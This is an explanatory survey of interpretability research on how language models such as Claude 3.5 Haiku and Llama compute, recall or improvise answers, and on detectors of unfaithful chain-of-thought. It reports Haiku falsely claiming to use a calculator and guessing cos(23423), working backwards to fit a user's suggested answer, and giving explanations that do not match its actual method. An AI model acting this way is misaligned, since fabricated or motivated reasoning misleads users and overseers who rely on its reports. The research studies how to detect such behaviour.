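Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it got 95. Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But the attribution graph for the answer contained the same size and last-digit paths as before, not this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learns to add as training adjusts its weights. Its explanation therefore may not match its method.

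Other models may use something closer to the school method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that probes could read carries, sums and individual digits in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and that these became readable in an orderly sequence through the layers. This evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't establish that the model used the carries to get its answer.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that conversations alone can't settle whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on the computation that produced it. The model writes the explanation in later forward passes, with the answer already in the text, so it could make up a plausible story from the answer alone. The model could also draw on the real cause without naming it. In Haiku's case, researchers could disturb the lookup feature for 6 and 9 while the model explains its answer and see whether the explanation changes.

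Models have some access to their own internal states. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted "thoughts" into models' internal activity. The models could at least sometimes detect and describe them. But noticing an inserted concept is much simpler than describing the steps of a calculation.

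Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) suggests why a model might be able to report some parts of a calculation and not others. The researchers found a small set of internal patterns in Claude, which they call the J-space, each linked to a word the model could go on to say. When they asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared in the J-space, followed by "seven" in later layers. Claude can report what is in the J-space much better than the rest of its internal activity, but the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the total. Claude might therefore be able to report the intermediate nine but not how it squared three. Haiku may likewise be unable to report its lookup features, though Anthropic describes no test of this on two-digit addition.

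Training might improve these reports. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can learn to describe their internal representations and mechanisms, and whether a model can explain itself better than explainers derived from other models can. A model could learn to give accurate explanations by studying many examples from outside, as a researcher would, so only an advantage over other models would suggest that it was using access to its own computation.

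## Working through steps or remembering the final answer

A model can answer a two-step question without going through the steps if it has stored the final answer. It might have stored "Austin" as the answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", just as it might have stored 56 as the answer to 7 × 8. If Texas moved its capital and someone corrected that one fact in the model, a model that first identifies Texas and then its capital would give the new city, while one that had stored the whole answer would still give "Austin".

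### Texas as an intermediate step

Swapping "Texas" features for "California" features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku can show whether it worked through steps or remembered the final answer. After the swap, Haiku said "Sacramento", but if it had only remembered the whole answer, it should still have said "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in features for places that are not US states. Those swaps had to be stronger to change the answer, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into a mechanism for state capitals.

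Haiku also represents the state and the request for a capital separately. Suppressing the "capital" features left the "Texas" features largely unchanged, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital. A general method would need this separation, because the same request has to work with any state.

The shortcut is a set of direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features that bypass "Texas". Both routes favour the same answer, so the output can't show how much each one contributed. The swap can't either, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate "California", and a strong enough activation could outweigh the shortcut. The experiment shows that the Texas step can decide the answer, but not how much it contributes without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every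 prompt they studied, so the same uncertainty probably applies to many other answers.

### Two-step questions in open models

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for intermediate steps across many prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The model has to get from the song to Stevie Wonder, and then from Wonder to his mother. Researchers call each step a hop and the intermediate answer, here Wonder, the bridge entity.

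Yang and colleagues tested the first hop by checking whether a description of Wonder increased the model's internal recall of him more than a description of someone else did. They tested the second by checking whether increasing this recall helped the model use its stored facts about him. The results depended heavily on the type of fact. The model used the two-step route in more than 80% of prompts for some types, but on average the evidence was substantial only for the first hop. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

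Some of these questions may have shortcuts. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to remove such questions from a set of 82,020. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also tested "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question for that model, because it could have guessed a famous spouse or linked Ono directly to the song. This removed 10–14% of the questions, depending on the model. The filter can miss questions that a model has memorised whole with their answers, because the model may recall the answer only when it sees the full wording.

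Biran and colleagues then compared questions that each model got right with questions it got wrong despite giving both facts correctly when asked for each separately. To look for the bridge entity, they copied the internal state at "Imagine" into another prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, and let the model continue. If it wrote about John Lennon, the state contained information about him. They looked for the final answer in the same way at the last word of the question.

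| Model | Bridge entity found, right answers | Bridge entity found, wrong answers | Final answer found, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 86% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 80% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 77% |

In half the models, the bridge entity appeared about as often before wrong answers as before right ones. Its presence is good evidence that the model took the first step, but it doesn't show that the model used the result or that the answer is right.

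Failing to find the bridge entity is even less informative. The last column covers answers that the models went on to give, so the information had to be there, yet the method missed it 14–29% of the time. When the method finds no intermediate step, the model may have remembered the whole answer or taken the step in a form the method can't detect.

The order in which the entities appear across layers also suggests two steps. When Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer around layer 17. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar order in a trained model, with the transition between the hops at layer 5.

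This order may explain why a model that knows both facts can still fail. If it identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. To test this, Biran and colleagues reran the question and copied a state from a later layer into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to finish. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the word where they made the copy. But they counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs, so some of the corrections may be luck. Also, the bridge entity appeared later in wrong answers than in correct ones in only four of the six models.

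### Ruling out a remembered answer

Invented facts are a stricter control because they can't have appeared in a model's earlier training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. Without writing out the steps, the models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but they failed to combine two invented facts. The successes are strong evidence that the models carried out both steps internally, since no training text contained the combined answer.

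The failures may reflect how the models learned the invented facts. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) argues that a model can represent a name in unrelated ways when it is the answer to one question and the subject of another, so nothing connects the two facts. Adding training examples that map each linking name to itself fixed this in small-scale experiments. Ordinary text may have a similar effect for real facts because writers repeat names. However, a one-layer model solved the task with a shortcut pattern rather than step-by-step inference. Success on a new combination of facts therefore rules out a stored answer but doesn't prove that the model worked through the steps in order.

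Silent inference also seems to require scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the necessary facts in the prompt, so a model only had to connect them. Three sentences gave people's birth years, and three more said that someone was born in the same year as one of those people. The prompt ended with a question about a birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Among models trained on a trillion tokens, only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of background text in the prompt.

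Larger commercial models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The questions connect largely unrelated facts, so a model is unlikely to have stored the answers. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Without writing any reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, while GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did clearly better than chance on four-step questions.

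The Gemini scores may be too high, because its reasoning can't be switched off. The test counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but the service that ran the model could have left out some of the reasoning. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% on two-step questions. Restricting the test to better-known facts raised its score to 52% but lowered Gemini's from 60% to 53%, so familiarity doesn't explain all of the variation.

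The arrangement of the steps mattered more. Gemini correctly answered 89% of questions that asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as an age and an atomic number. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number was that sum, it scored 36%. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 86% to 7%. A model can recall two numbers at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has added them. These results fit the idea that models run out of layers before they finish the steps, although the tests measured only answers, not internal activity.

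### A direction for reasoning

A maths problem usually takes many more steps, but a model may have seen the same problem and its answer in training. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for an internal signal that separates reasoning from memory. At each layer, they recorded the state at the end of each question, just before the model answers, and calculated:

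direction = average state on reasoning questions − average state on memory questions

The reasoning questions included GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the memory questions included PopQA, a set of factual questions. For MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, GPT-4o scored how much reasoning each question needed. In four families of small open models, the direction separated reasoning questions from memory questions across subjects and languages. A question's position along the direction also correlated with GPT-4o's score (0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B).

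Shifting Llama 3 8B's internal state along this direction towards reasoning raised its score on GSM8K from 49% to 53%, and on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro from 24% to 34%. Shifting it the other way raised its scores on memory questions by 2 to 7 percentage points. Hong and colleagues had first tuned the size of the shift on separate questions, and other models sometimes gained nothing.

The labels are a more serious problem, because they describe the question and not how the model answered it. A GSM8K problem counts as reasoning even if the model remembers the answer. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, extracted a similar direction from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using 400 questions with similar length distributions in the two groups. The direction separated maths problems from factual questions perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but a classifier that saw only the words of the question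 reached 0.991. The direction may therefore mostly indicate that a question looks like maths. In a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems, the extracted direction still separated the groups perfectly, but its average cosine similarity to the original was only 0.45.

Hong and colleagues' better evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with the numbers and other details changed. When they pushed the models away from reasoning, scores fell more on the changed problems than on the originals, and a slight push raised scores on the originals a little. They suggest that the models had seen some of the originals in training and were relying on memory. A difference in vocabulary is unlikely to explain the result, because the two sets are worded so similarly. But the scores are averages, so they can't be used to tell which answers a model remembered.

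### Benchmark answers seen in training

Some models have clearly seen test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The model accurately reconstructed the rest of the question in more than half of cases. When it saw only 80% of each question, it answered 63.8% of them correctly.

A model that writes out its steps may still be recalling the answer from memory. *LogitTrace* (2025) shows a model that received only a few keywords from a problem and still produced the correct answer with a full worked solution. The model had probably memorized the solution along with the answer.

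*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) proposes two tests for models that answer correctly without any written reasoning. The first makes a small edit that changes the question's meaning, and a model that remembered the answer should still give the old one. The second rewords the question without changing its meaning, which may prevent recall but should not affect reasoning. The keyword example suggests that the rewording test is weaker, because if a few keywords can trigger a memory, a paraphrase probably will too.

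*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for the layers that retrieve leaked answers in Qwen2.5 models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version, resetting layers 18 to 20 cut the number of correct answers on 38 leaked MATH-500 problems from 15 to one. In the main experiments, accuracy stayed stable on problems that showed no sign of leakage when these layers were manipulated, so the damage was not a general loss of ability. The evidence covers only one family of models, and these layers alone could not reproduce the full effect.

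### When a remembered answer competes with a calculated one

A model can work out the right answer and still give one it remembers. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites existing problems so that they ask for a different quantity. In one example, this changed the correct answer from 20 to −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, but then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and that 100 − |−1| = 20, when it equals 99. The models tested gave the original answer more often on older benchmarks than on newer ones such as AIME 2025. This fits with the models remembering those answers, because older problems have had more time to get into training data.

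Du and colleagues traced a similar conflict to individual neurons in a small transformer that had learned addition and then memorised some false sums. For one problem, it had memorised 6108 instead of the correct 7564. Before memorisation, one neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, so it would normally have supported the correct answer. Afterwards, its activity on this problem dropped sharply, which helped produce the false answer. The model had stored the exception partly by altering its method of addition, so researchers can't expect every memorised answer to be stored in a separate part of the network.

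Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes such a conflict in a much larger model. In one transcript from training, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", derived 24 again, and still gave 48 as its final answer. The correct answer was 24, but training had mistakenly rewarded 48. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing" and often observed it on problems with incorrect training labels.

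An attribution graph traced the final 48 to a "say 48" feature that was active during the problem statement, before the model had written any reasoning. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, which describes internal activity in words, on a token from the problem statement, and the description included "the standard answer is 48". Both results support Anthropic's interpretation that the model had memorised the wrong answer, though they come from a single transcript. Anthropic did not observe this kind of distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to be common outside training.

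## Tracing the circuit behind a calculation and behind a made-up one

Claude 3.5 Haiku can compute √0.64 but not, at least directly, cos(23423). It answers both with some written steps and a number stated confidently. Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for both problems to see whether the difference was visible inside the model. They also traced a version of the cosine problem in which the user suggested an answer.

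### Three answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku

For √0.64, the graph showed Haiku taking the square root of 64 to get 8, then turning that into 0.8. This matched its written reasoning. Haiku may have recalled the 8, but the 0.8 still counts as computed.

Haiku claimed to find cos(23423) with a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model was probably guessing. They call this bullshitting, in Frankfurt's sense.

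The real calculation is hard to do without writing anything down. The cosine repeats every 2π, or about 6.283, so the first step is to remove 3,727 full turns from 23,423. That leaves 5.568 radians, whose cosine is about 0.755. Because there are so many turns, even a small error in π makes the result badly wrong. Rounding π to 3.14 gives 0.17.

In the version with a suggested answer, the user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and got 4. The problem multiplies the cosine by 5, so a final answer of 4 requires a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8. The graph showed Haiku working backwards to this value. Features for 5 came from the prompt and from the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". Together with features for the suggested 4, they activated features for 4/5 = 0.8, which led to features for saying "8". Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

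The result was close to the true cosine only because the user's suggestion was close. Someone who roughly checked 0.8 on a calculator might have accepted the reasoning.

This answer doesn't fit neatly into the categories of computed, recalled and improvised. Haiku did divide 4 by 5, but the result didn't depend on 23,423, so it isn't a computed answer to the cosine problem. To catch this error, a detector would have to look for signs of calculation and also check that the calculation started from the right numbers.

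### Testing the backward reasoning

To check the graph for the suggested answer, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the original model, and activity further along the circuit fell every time. Suppressing the features for saying "8" or for 4/5 = 0.8 made responses beginning with 8 less likely, and suppressing those for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8.

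The changes in the output are the best part of this evidence, because the technique holds features at chosen values up to a certain layer, and effects on other features before that layer therefore agree with the graph automatically. Ameisen and colleagues report that they typically try an intervention at several layers and keep the result from the layer with the largest effect. This makes it easier to confirm that a feature matters than to show that it matters as much as the graph implies.

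The researchers also changed the suggested answer, a test that doesn't require access to the model's internals. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user had suggested. In the square root problem, it always found that √64 is 8 and reached the correct final answer, although it sometimes second-guessed itself. This is strong evidence that the suggestion determined the cosine answer but not the square root answer.

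The test doesn't work on the calculator response because that prompt contained no suggestion. A similar test would change the number in the problem and check whether the model's answer changes correctly. The cosine of 23,424 is 0.960 and the cosine of 23,425 is 0.282, and guesses would be unlikely to follow such large, irregular jumps.

A guess can still draw on some mathematical knowledge. For a random angle, the chance that the cosine is above *c* or below −*c* is:

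chance = 2 · arccos(c) / π

The cosine of a random angle has a 29% chance of being above 0.9 or below −0.9, but only a 6% chance of being between −0.1 and 0.1, although the total width is the same. This is because the cosine changes slowly near its peaks, so more angles give values close to 1 and −1. Lindsey and colleagues note that Haiku could have used this pattern to favour certain digits without the graph showing it. If it did, its answer would be better informed but still improvised.

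### When a graph shows no calculation

The evidence that Haiku guessed is weaker than the evidence that it worked backwards. Researchers found a circuit for the backward reasoning and disturbed it. Their evidence for the guess is that they found no circuit for the calculation, but attribution graphs often miss parts of what a model computes.

Since the graphs give satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, suppose that they reveal a real calculation a quarter of the time and never show one that isn't there. If a calculation and a guess are equally likely to begin with, a graph without a calculation raises the chance of a guess to just 57%:

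0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.57

This is only an illustration, because the quarter is not a measured detection rate. But it suggests that most of the evidence that Haiku guessed comes from outside the graph. That evidence is that Haiku falsely claimed to use a calculator and that the calculation is probably too hard for it to do silently.

Another weakness is that Lindsey and colleagues chose the three responses by hand and had a clear idea of what they would find. They describe the setup as somewhat artificial. An auditor who doesn't know in advance whether a model is guessing has a harder job.

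Some of the model's activity is also missing from the graph. The largest replacement for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and researchers can't trace what causes the activity in the error nodes. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace why the refusal features were active. An unusual calculation could be just as hard to trace.

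Graphs normally leave out inactive features too, even when the fact that they were inactive helps explain the output. For example, Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and evidence that it knows the subject can suppress them. To explain why Haiku answered instead of declining, researchers need to know why these features were inactive. They can add inactive features to a graph, but they first have to guess which of the millions are relevant.

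People also have to interpret what the graph does show, usually by sorting dozens of features into groups with similar meanings. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to automate this step, with useful results on 15 reference graphs from one model. The method ignores where a feature is active and how features influence each other, both of which a human analyst would consider.

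The original graphs also can't show why the model attended to the suggested 4, because they hold attention fixed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features related to flattery or to using hints might be responsible, but they couldn't check this.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly filled this gap. They split the score behind each attention weight into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the position it attends to:

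attention score = sum over feature pairs (effect of feature *i* here with feature *j* there) + bias and error terms

This helped explain the model's answer to the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, which the earlier graph couldn't explain. Certain heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct, especially when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers suppressed these features on option B and added them to another option, the model's preference changed accordingly.

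Researchers could use the same method to study why Haiku attended to the suggested 4, but it wouldn't give a complete account. Positions compete for attention, so explaining why a head attended to one position can require explaining why it didn't attend to others, and the method can't yet automatically identify the important negative effects. It also uses a different kind of feature, which makes the steps inside MLPs harder to trace.

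A later case raises the same problem of interpreting an absence. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studied a model trained to reason at length, which proposed an answer of 70 and then wrote "Wait". The graph for "Wait" showed no features for checking the answer or for uncertainty, and no meaningful influence from the 70. The word might therefore be a habit of style rather than the result of a check. But the graph covers only what reasoning training added to the model, so it would not show any checking that the original model could already do.

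### Turning graphs into an error detector

Lindsey and colleagues asked whether faithful and unfaithful reasoning leave signatures that are general enough for an automatic classifier. The closest early attempt came from researchers at Meta. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier on thousands of attribution graphs from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They call the method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, or CRV. It has four stages:

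1. Replace each MLP with a transcoder, which has 131,072 possible features and allows 128 to be active at a time.
2. Draw an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning.
3. Reduce each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strong they are, which layers they are in and how densely they are connected. The list also includes the probability of the most likely next token.
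4. Train a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from this list whether the step is wrong.

The classifier uses only statistics about the features, not their meanings, so it doesn't look for a missing calculation the way a person reading the cosine graph would.

The researchers tested CRV on arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, on logical expressions made of "true" and "false" (the Boolean task), and on GSM8K word problems. They compared it with measures of the model's confidence and with other methods that use its internal states. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong steps.

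| Task | Wrong steps | CRV | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 |

CRV did best on every task, but it would raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of wrong arithmetic steps, it would have to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 arithmetic steps with 120 errors, it would catch about 114 errors and flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong. On the other two tasks, it would have to flag about 80% of correct steps to catch the same share of errors. The Boolean result is also uncertain because the test set has only about 50 errors.

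Simple probes trained on the same steps did surprisingly badly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.56, barely better than chance. They used the model's average state over each step, which may have blurred the signal, although a probe on the last token did slightly worse. On two of the three tasks, the best layer for the probe was the first, before the model had done any processing. CRV's lead over these probes is therefore weak evidence that a detector needs attribution graphs.

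It's also unclear how much the shape of the graph matters. Zhao and colleagues describe the differences as structural fingerprints of error, but removing all the measures of how the nodes are connected lowered the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing the measures of feature strength and influence lowered it to 0.883. Much of the signal seems to come from which parts of the model are active and how strongly, which researchers might be able to measure without drawing a graph.

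Zhao and colleagues drew each graph at the last token of a finished step, where the model is predicting what to write next. The graph therefore doesn't directly record how the model produced the step's result, and some of the signal could come from the effect of a mistake already in the text.

They also drew the graph just before each step began. The AUROC fell to 0.860 for arithmetic and 0.687 for Boolean steps but stayed at 0.703 for GSM8K. A mistake in the step's text can't explain these scores, because the step hadn't been written yet, but the step's difficulty could.

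### Signatures that differ between tasks

CRV's signatures of error mostly didn't work on tasks the classifier had never seen, which suggests they aren't general. Each row of the next table shows how a classifier trained on one task, or on all three, performed on each task.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
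| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, below the best alternative in the first table, even though GSM8K problems are largely arithmetic. Two of the scores are below 0.5, meaning the classifier tended to rank correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several patterns of error. That doesn't help with kinds of task that have no labelled examples.

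*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to lines of code written by Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The AUROC was 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++. Training the classifier on one language and testing it on another lowered the AUROC to between 0.532 and 0.622.

He and colleagues describe this transfer as robust because the transferred classifiers always beat a simple measure of the model's confidence. But that measure performed close to chance, and on C++ another existing method, which needs no training, scored 0.591, about as well as the better of the two transferred classifiers.

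When Zhao and colleagues plotted their graphs by similarity, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. The code study found the reverse, with correct lines clustered inside the wider spread of wrong ones. The results could both be correct, since the models and tasks differ, but their disagreement makes a universal signature of error less likely.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studied models that answer questions using documents supplied by a search system, with 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers per dataset. Across several datasets, graphs for correct answers were consistently deeper than graphs for incorrect ones and spread influence more evenly.

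A model might take a short route to an answer when it recalls a fact as well as when it guesses, so a shallow graph could accompany a reliable answer on questions that call for recall.

### Correcting a mistake

Zhao and colleagues also used CRV to find the causes of particular errors. In one case, Llama was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the remaining 7, which led to 105 instead of 147. CRV flagged the multiplication step. The researchers traced the error to an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer and set that feature to zero. The model then added 14 and 7 to get 21 and multiplied by 7 to get 147.

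In another case, the model evaluated −(5 + 4 × 9) as −42 instead of −41, because it subtracted 41 from −1. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead.

These examples show that the chosen features affected which operation the model wrote next. They are weaker evidence about the signatures that CRV learned, because the researchers picked both cases and because a last-layer feature that promotes multiplication should make multiplication more likely whether or not it is part of an error signature. He and colleagues report a similar correction to a faulty line in a search program, again as a case study.

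### Wrong steps and guessed steps

The multiplication error also shows why CRV can't be treated as a detector of made-up answers. The step 7 × 14 = 98 is correct arithmetic, and the model may well have computed it properly, but it is labelled "wrong" because the multiplication came too early. A lucky guess would be labelled "correct", so CRV learns to separate right steps from wrong ones, regardless of whether the model computed or improvised them.

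The labels are imperfect even as labels of correctness. Llama 3.3 70B judged every step, and for the arithmetic and Boolean tasks the researchers kept only steps where its verdict matched that of a separate program. They had no such program for GSM8K. On about 700 arithmetic and Boolean steps, the judge agreed with people 84% of the time, and people agreed with each other 87% of the time. Most disagreements were about steps after an earlier mistake, so the researchers discarded everything after the first wrong step.

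Zhao and colleagues say CRV also takes orders of magnitude more computing power than simpler detectors. They trained the transcoders on 32 high-end graphics processors, and the method then needs a new graph for every step. They present it as a scientific instrument, not something to run while a model answers users, and they tested it on only one model.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original question about faithfulness in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. They used CRV's transcoders on the same Llama model, but their labels mark reasoning that people judged unfaithful. This includes reasoning written to justify an answer already chosen, as in Haiku's backward calculation, and chains of steps that don't really lead to the answer.

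CIE-Scorer first picks out a few informative tokens in each sentence, which are those the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change the rest of the sentence or what follows. It builds a small circuit for each sentence and summarises how the circuits relate to each other across the whole response. It then makes a similar summary from the model's ordinary internal states as it processes the written sentences. The method treats a large distance between the two summaries as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

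CIE-Scorer classified 69% to 78% of responses correctly across four datasets covering logic, general facts, maths and biology. A language model that judged only the text scored 53% to 74%. CRV ran out of memory on two of the datasets, using a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. On the other two, it scored 63% and 68%, compared with 77–78% for CIE-Scorer. Tracing fewer tokens cut peak memory use by about half.

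Both summaries that the method compares come from inside the model, although its name suggests a comparison between what the model did and what it wrote. Shen and colleagues trained the system to make the distance between them small for faithful examples and large for unfaithful ones. A large distance therefore means that a response resembles the unfaithful training examples, but it doesn't show that the explanation is false. The system transferred well between some datasets, but when the maths dataset was involved, its performance was mostly less than half that of a detector trained on the target dataset.

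Some of the labels may be wrong, because people assigned them using visible signs in the responses, and reasoning made up to fit an answer can still look natural. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) instead creates examples whose origin is known by having models either solve a problem or justify a given answer, with the same correct result in both cases. Testing graph-based detectors on such pairs would help show whether the detectors respond to how a model reached its answer or only to its mistakes.

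## Recalling a fact, following a surface cue, and guessing

A model may answer a question about a single fact without any intermediate result for researchers to look for. It might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" in one step, whether it recalls the fact or relies on the sound of the name. Researchers have instead tried to find out which parts of the network the answer depends on.

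### The standard account of recall

The standard account of factual recall began with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, an early model with 48 layers. The paper tested 1,000 facts, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. The MLPs at that position had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention later copies these to the end of the prompt.

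Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, divided factual recall into three steps. Given "Beats Music is owned by", early MLPs first add many attributes of Beats Music to the state at the end of its name. Information about the relation "is owned by" then moves to the last position in the prompt. Finally, attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract "Apple" from the subject's state. The first step adds far more information than the prompt requires. When the researchers decoded GPT-2 XL's state for "Iron Man" into words, the top results included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

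To test this account, they stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, which lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. They observed the extraction step in only about 70% of predictions, so the account doesn't cover every correct answer.

Recall in newer models looks less orderly. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) traced 2,000 correct answers in each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For example, in a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they froze the state at her name from some layer onwards and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, the state was enough to produce the correct answer by about layer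 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Reaching that point usually took several layers, but 33% of the routes in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer along the way.

In more than 80% of cases, the researchers also found a second, deeper set of layers that could produce the same answer, though they don't know whether models use this second set without intervention. They call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". Meng and colleagues had made GPT-2 XL associate the Space Needle with Paris by editing a single MLP layer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that such an edit can work at any stage that recall has to pass through, so its success doesn't show that the fact was stored there. Because recall may take more than one route, a detector that measures only one part of the network could miss some recalled answers.

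### Separating recall from cues and guesses

All three studies examined only correct answers, and models don't recall every answer they get right. Merkel's mother tongue, for instance, is easy to guess from her name. Saynova and colleagues created the PRISM datasets to study recall, cues and guesses separately. They filled sentence templates with names and sorted the completions of GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models by three criteria:

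1. **Fact completion.** The model gives an answer of the right type, such as a country when the prompt asks about citizenship.
2. **Confidence.** The answer is among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt.
3. **No reliance on surface cues.** The researchers find no cue that suggests the answer, and the subject is popular enough that the model has probably memorised the fact.

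To find surface cues, the researchers check whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name and whether the model links a person's name to the place in question. They also replace the name with "he", "she" or "it" and check whether the prompt still leads the model to the same answer. Their threshold for popularity is more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views.

The three criteria define four scenarios: ordinary text, guessing, following a surface cue, and exact recall. Ordinary text fails the first criterion. A guess is an answer about an obscure subject that the model gives for only one wording of the prompt. To find answers based on surface cues, the researchers invented names and kept confident answers that matched exactly one type of cue. Exact recall meets all three criteria and must also be correct. Guesses and answers based on cues both count as improvised.

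The table gives a GPT-2 XL example of each scenario and roughly how much the answer's probability fell when the researchers blocked attention from the last position.

| Scenario | Example | Subject blocked | Rest of prompt blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of *Singapore* | 80% | 15–45% |
| Surface cue | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of *Ukraine* | little or none | 20% |
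| Guess | Sonar Kollektiv originated in *Russia* (correct: Berlin) | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | Nara also enjoyed success in *the* | 7% | 50% |

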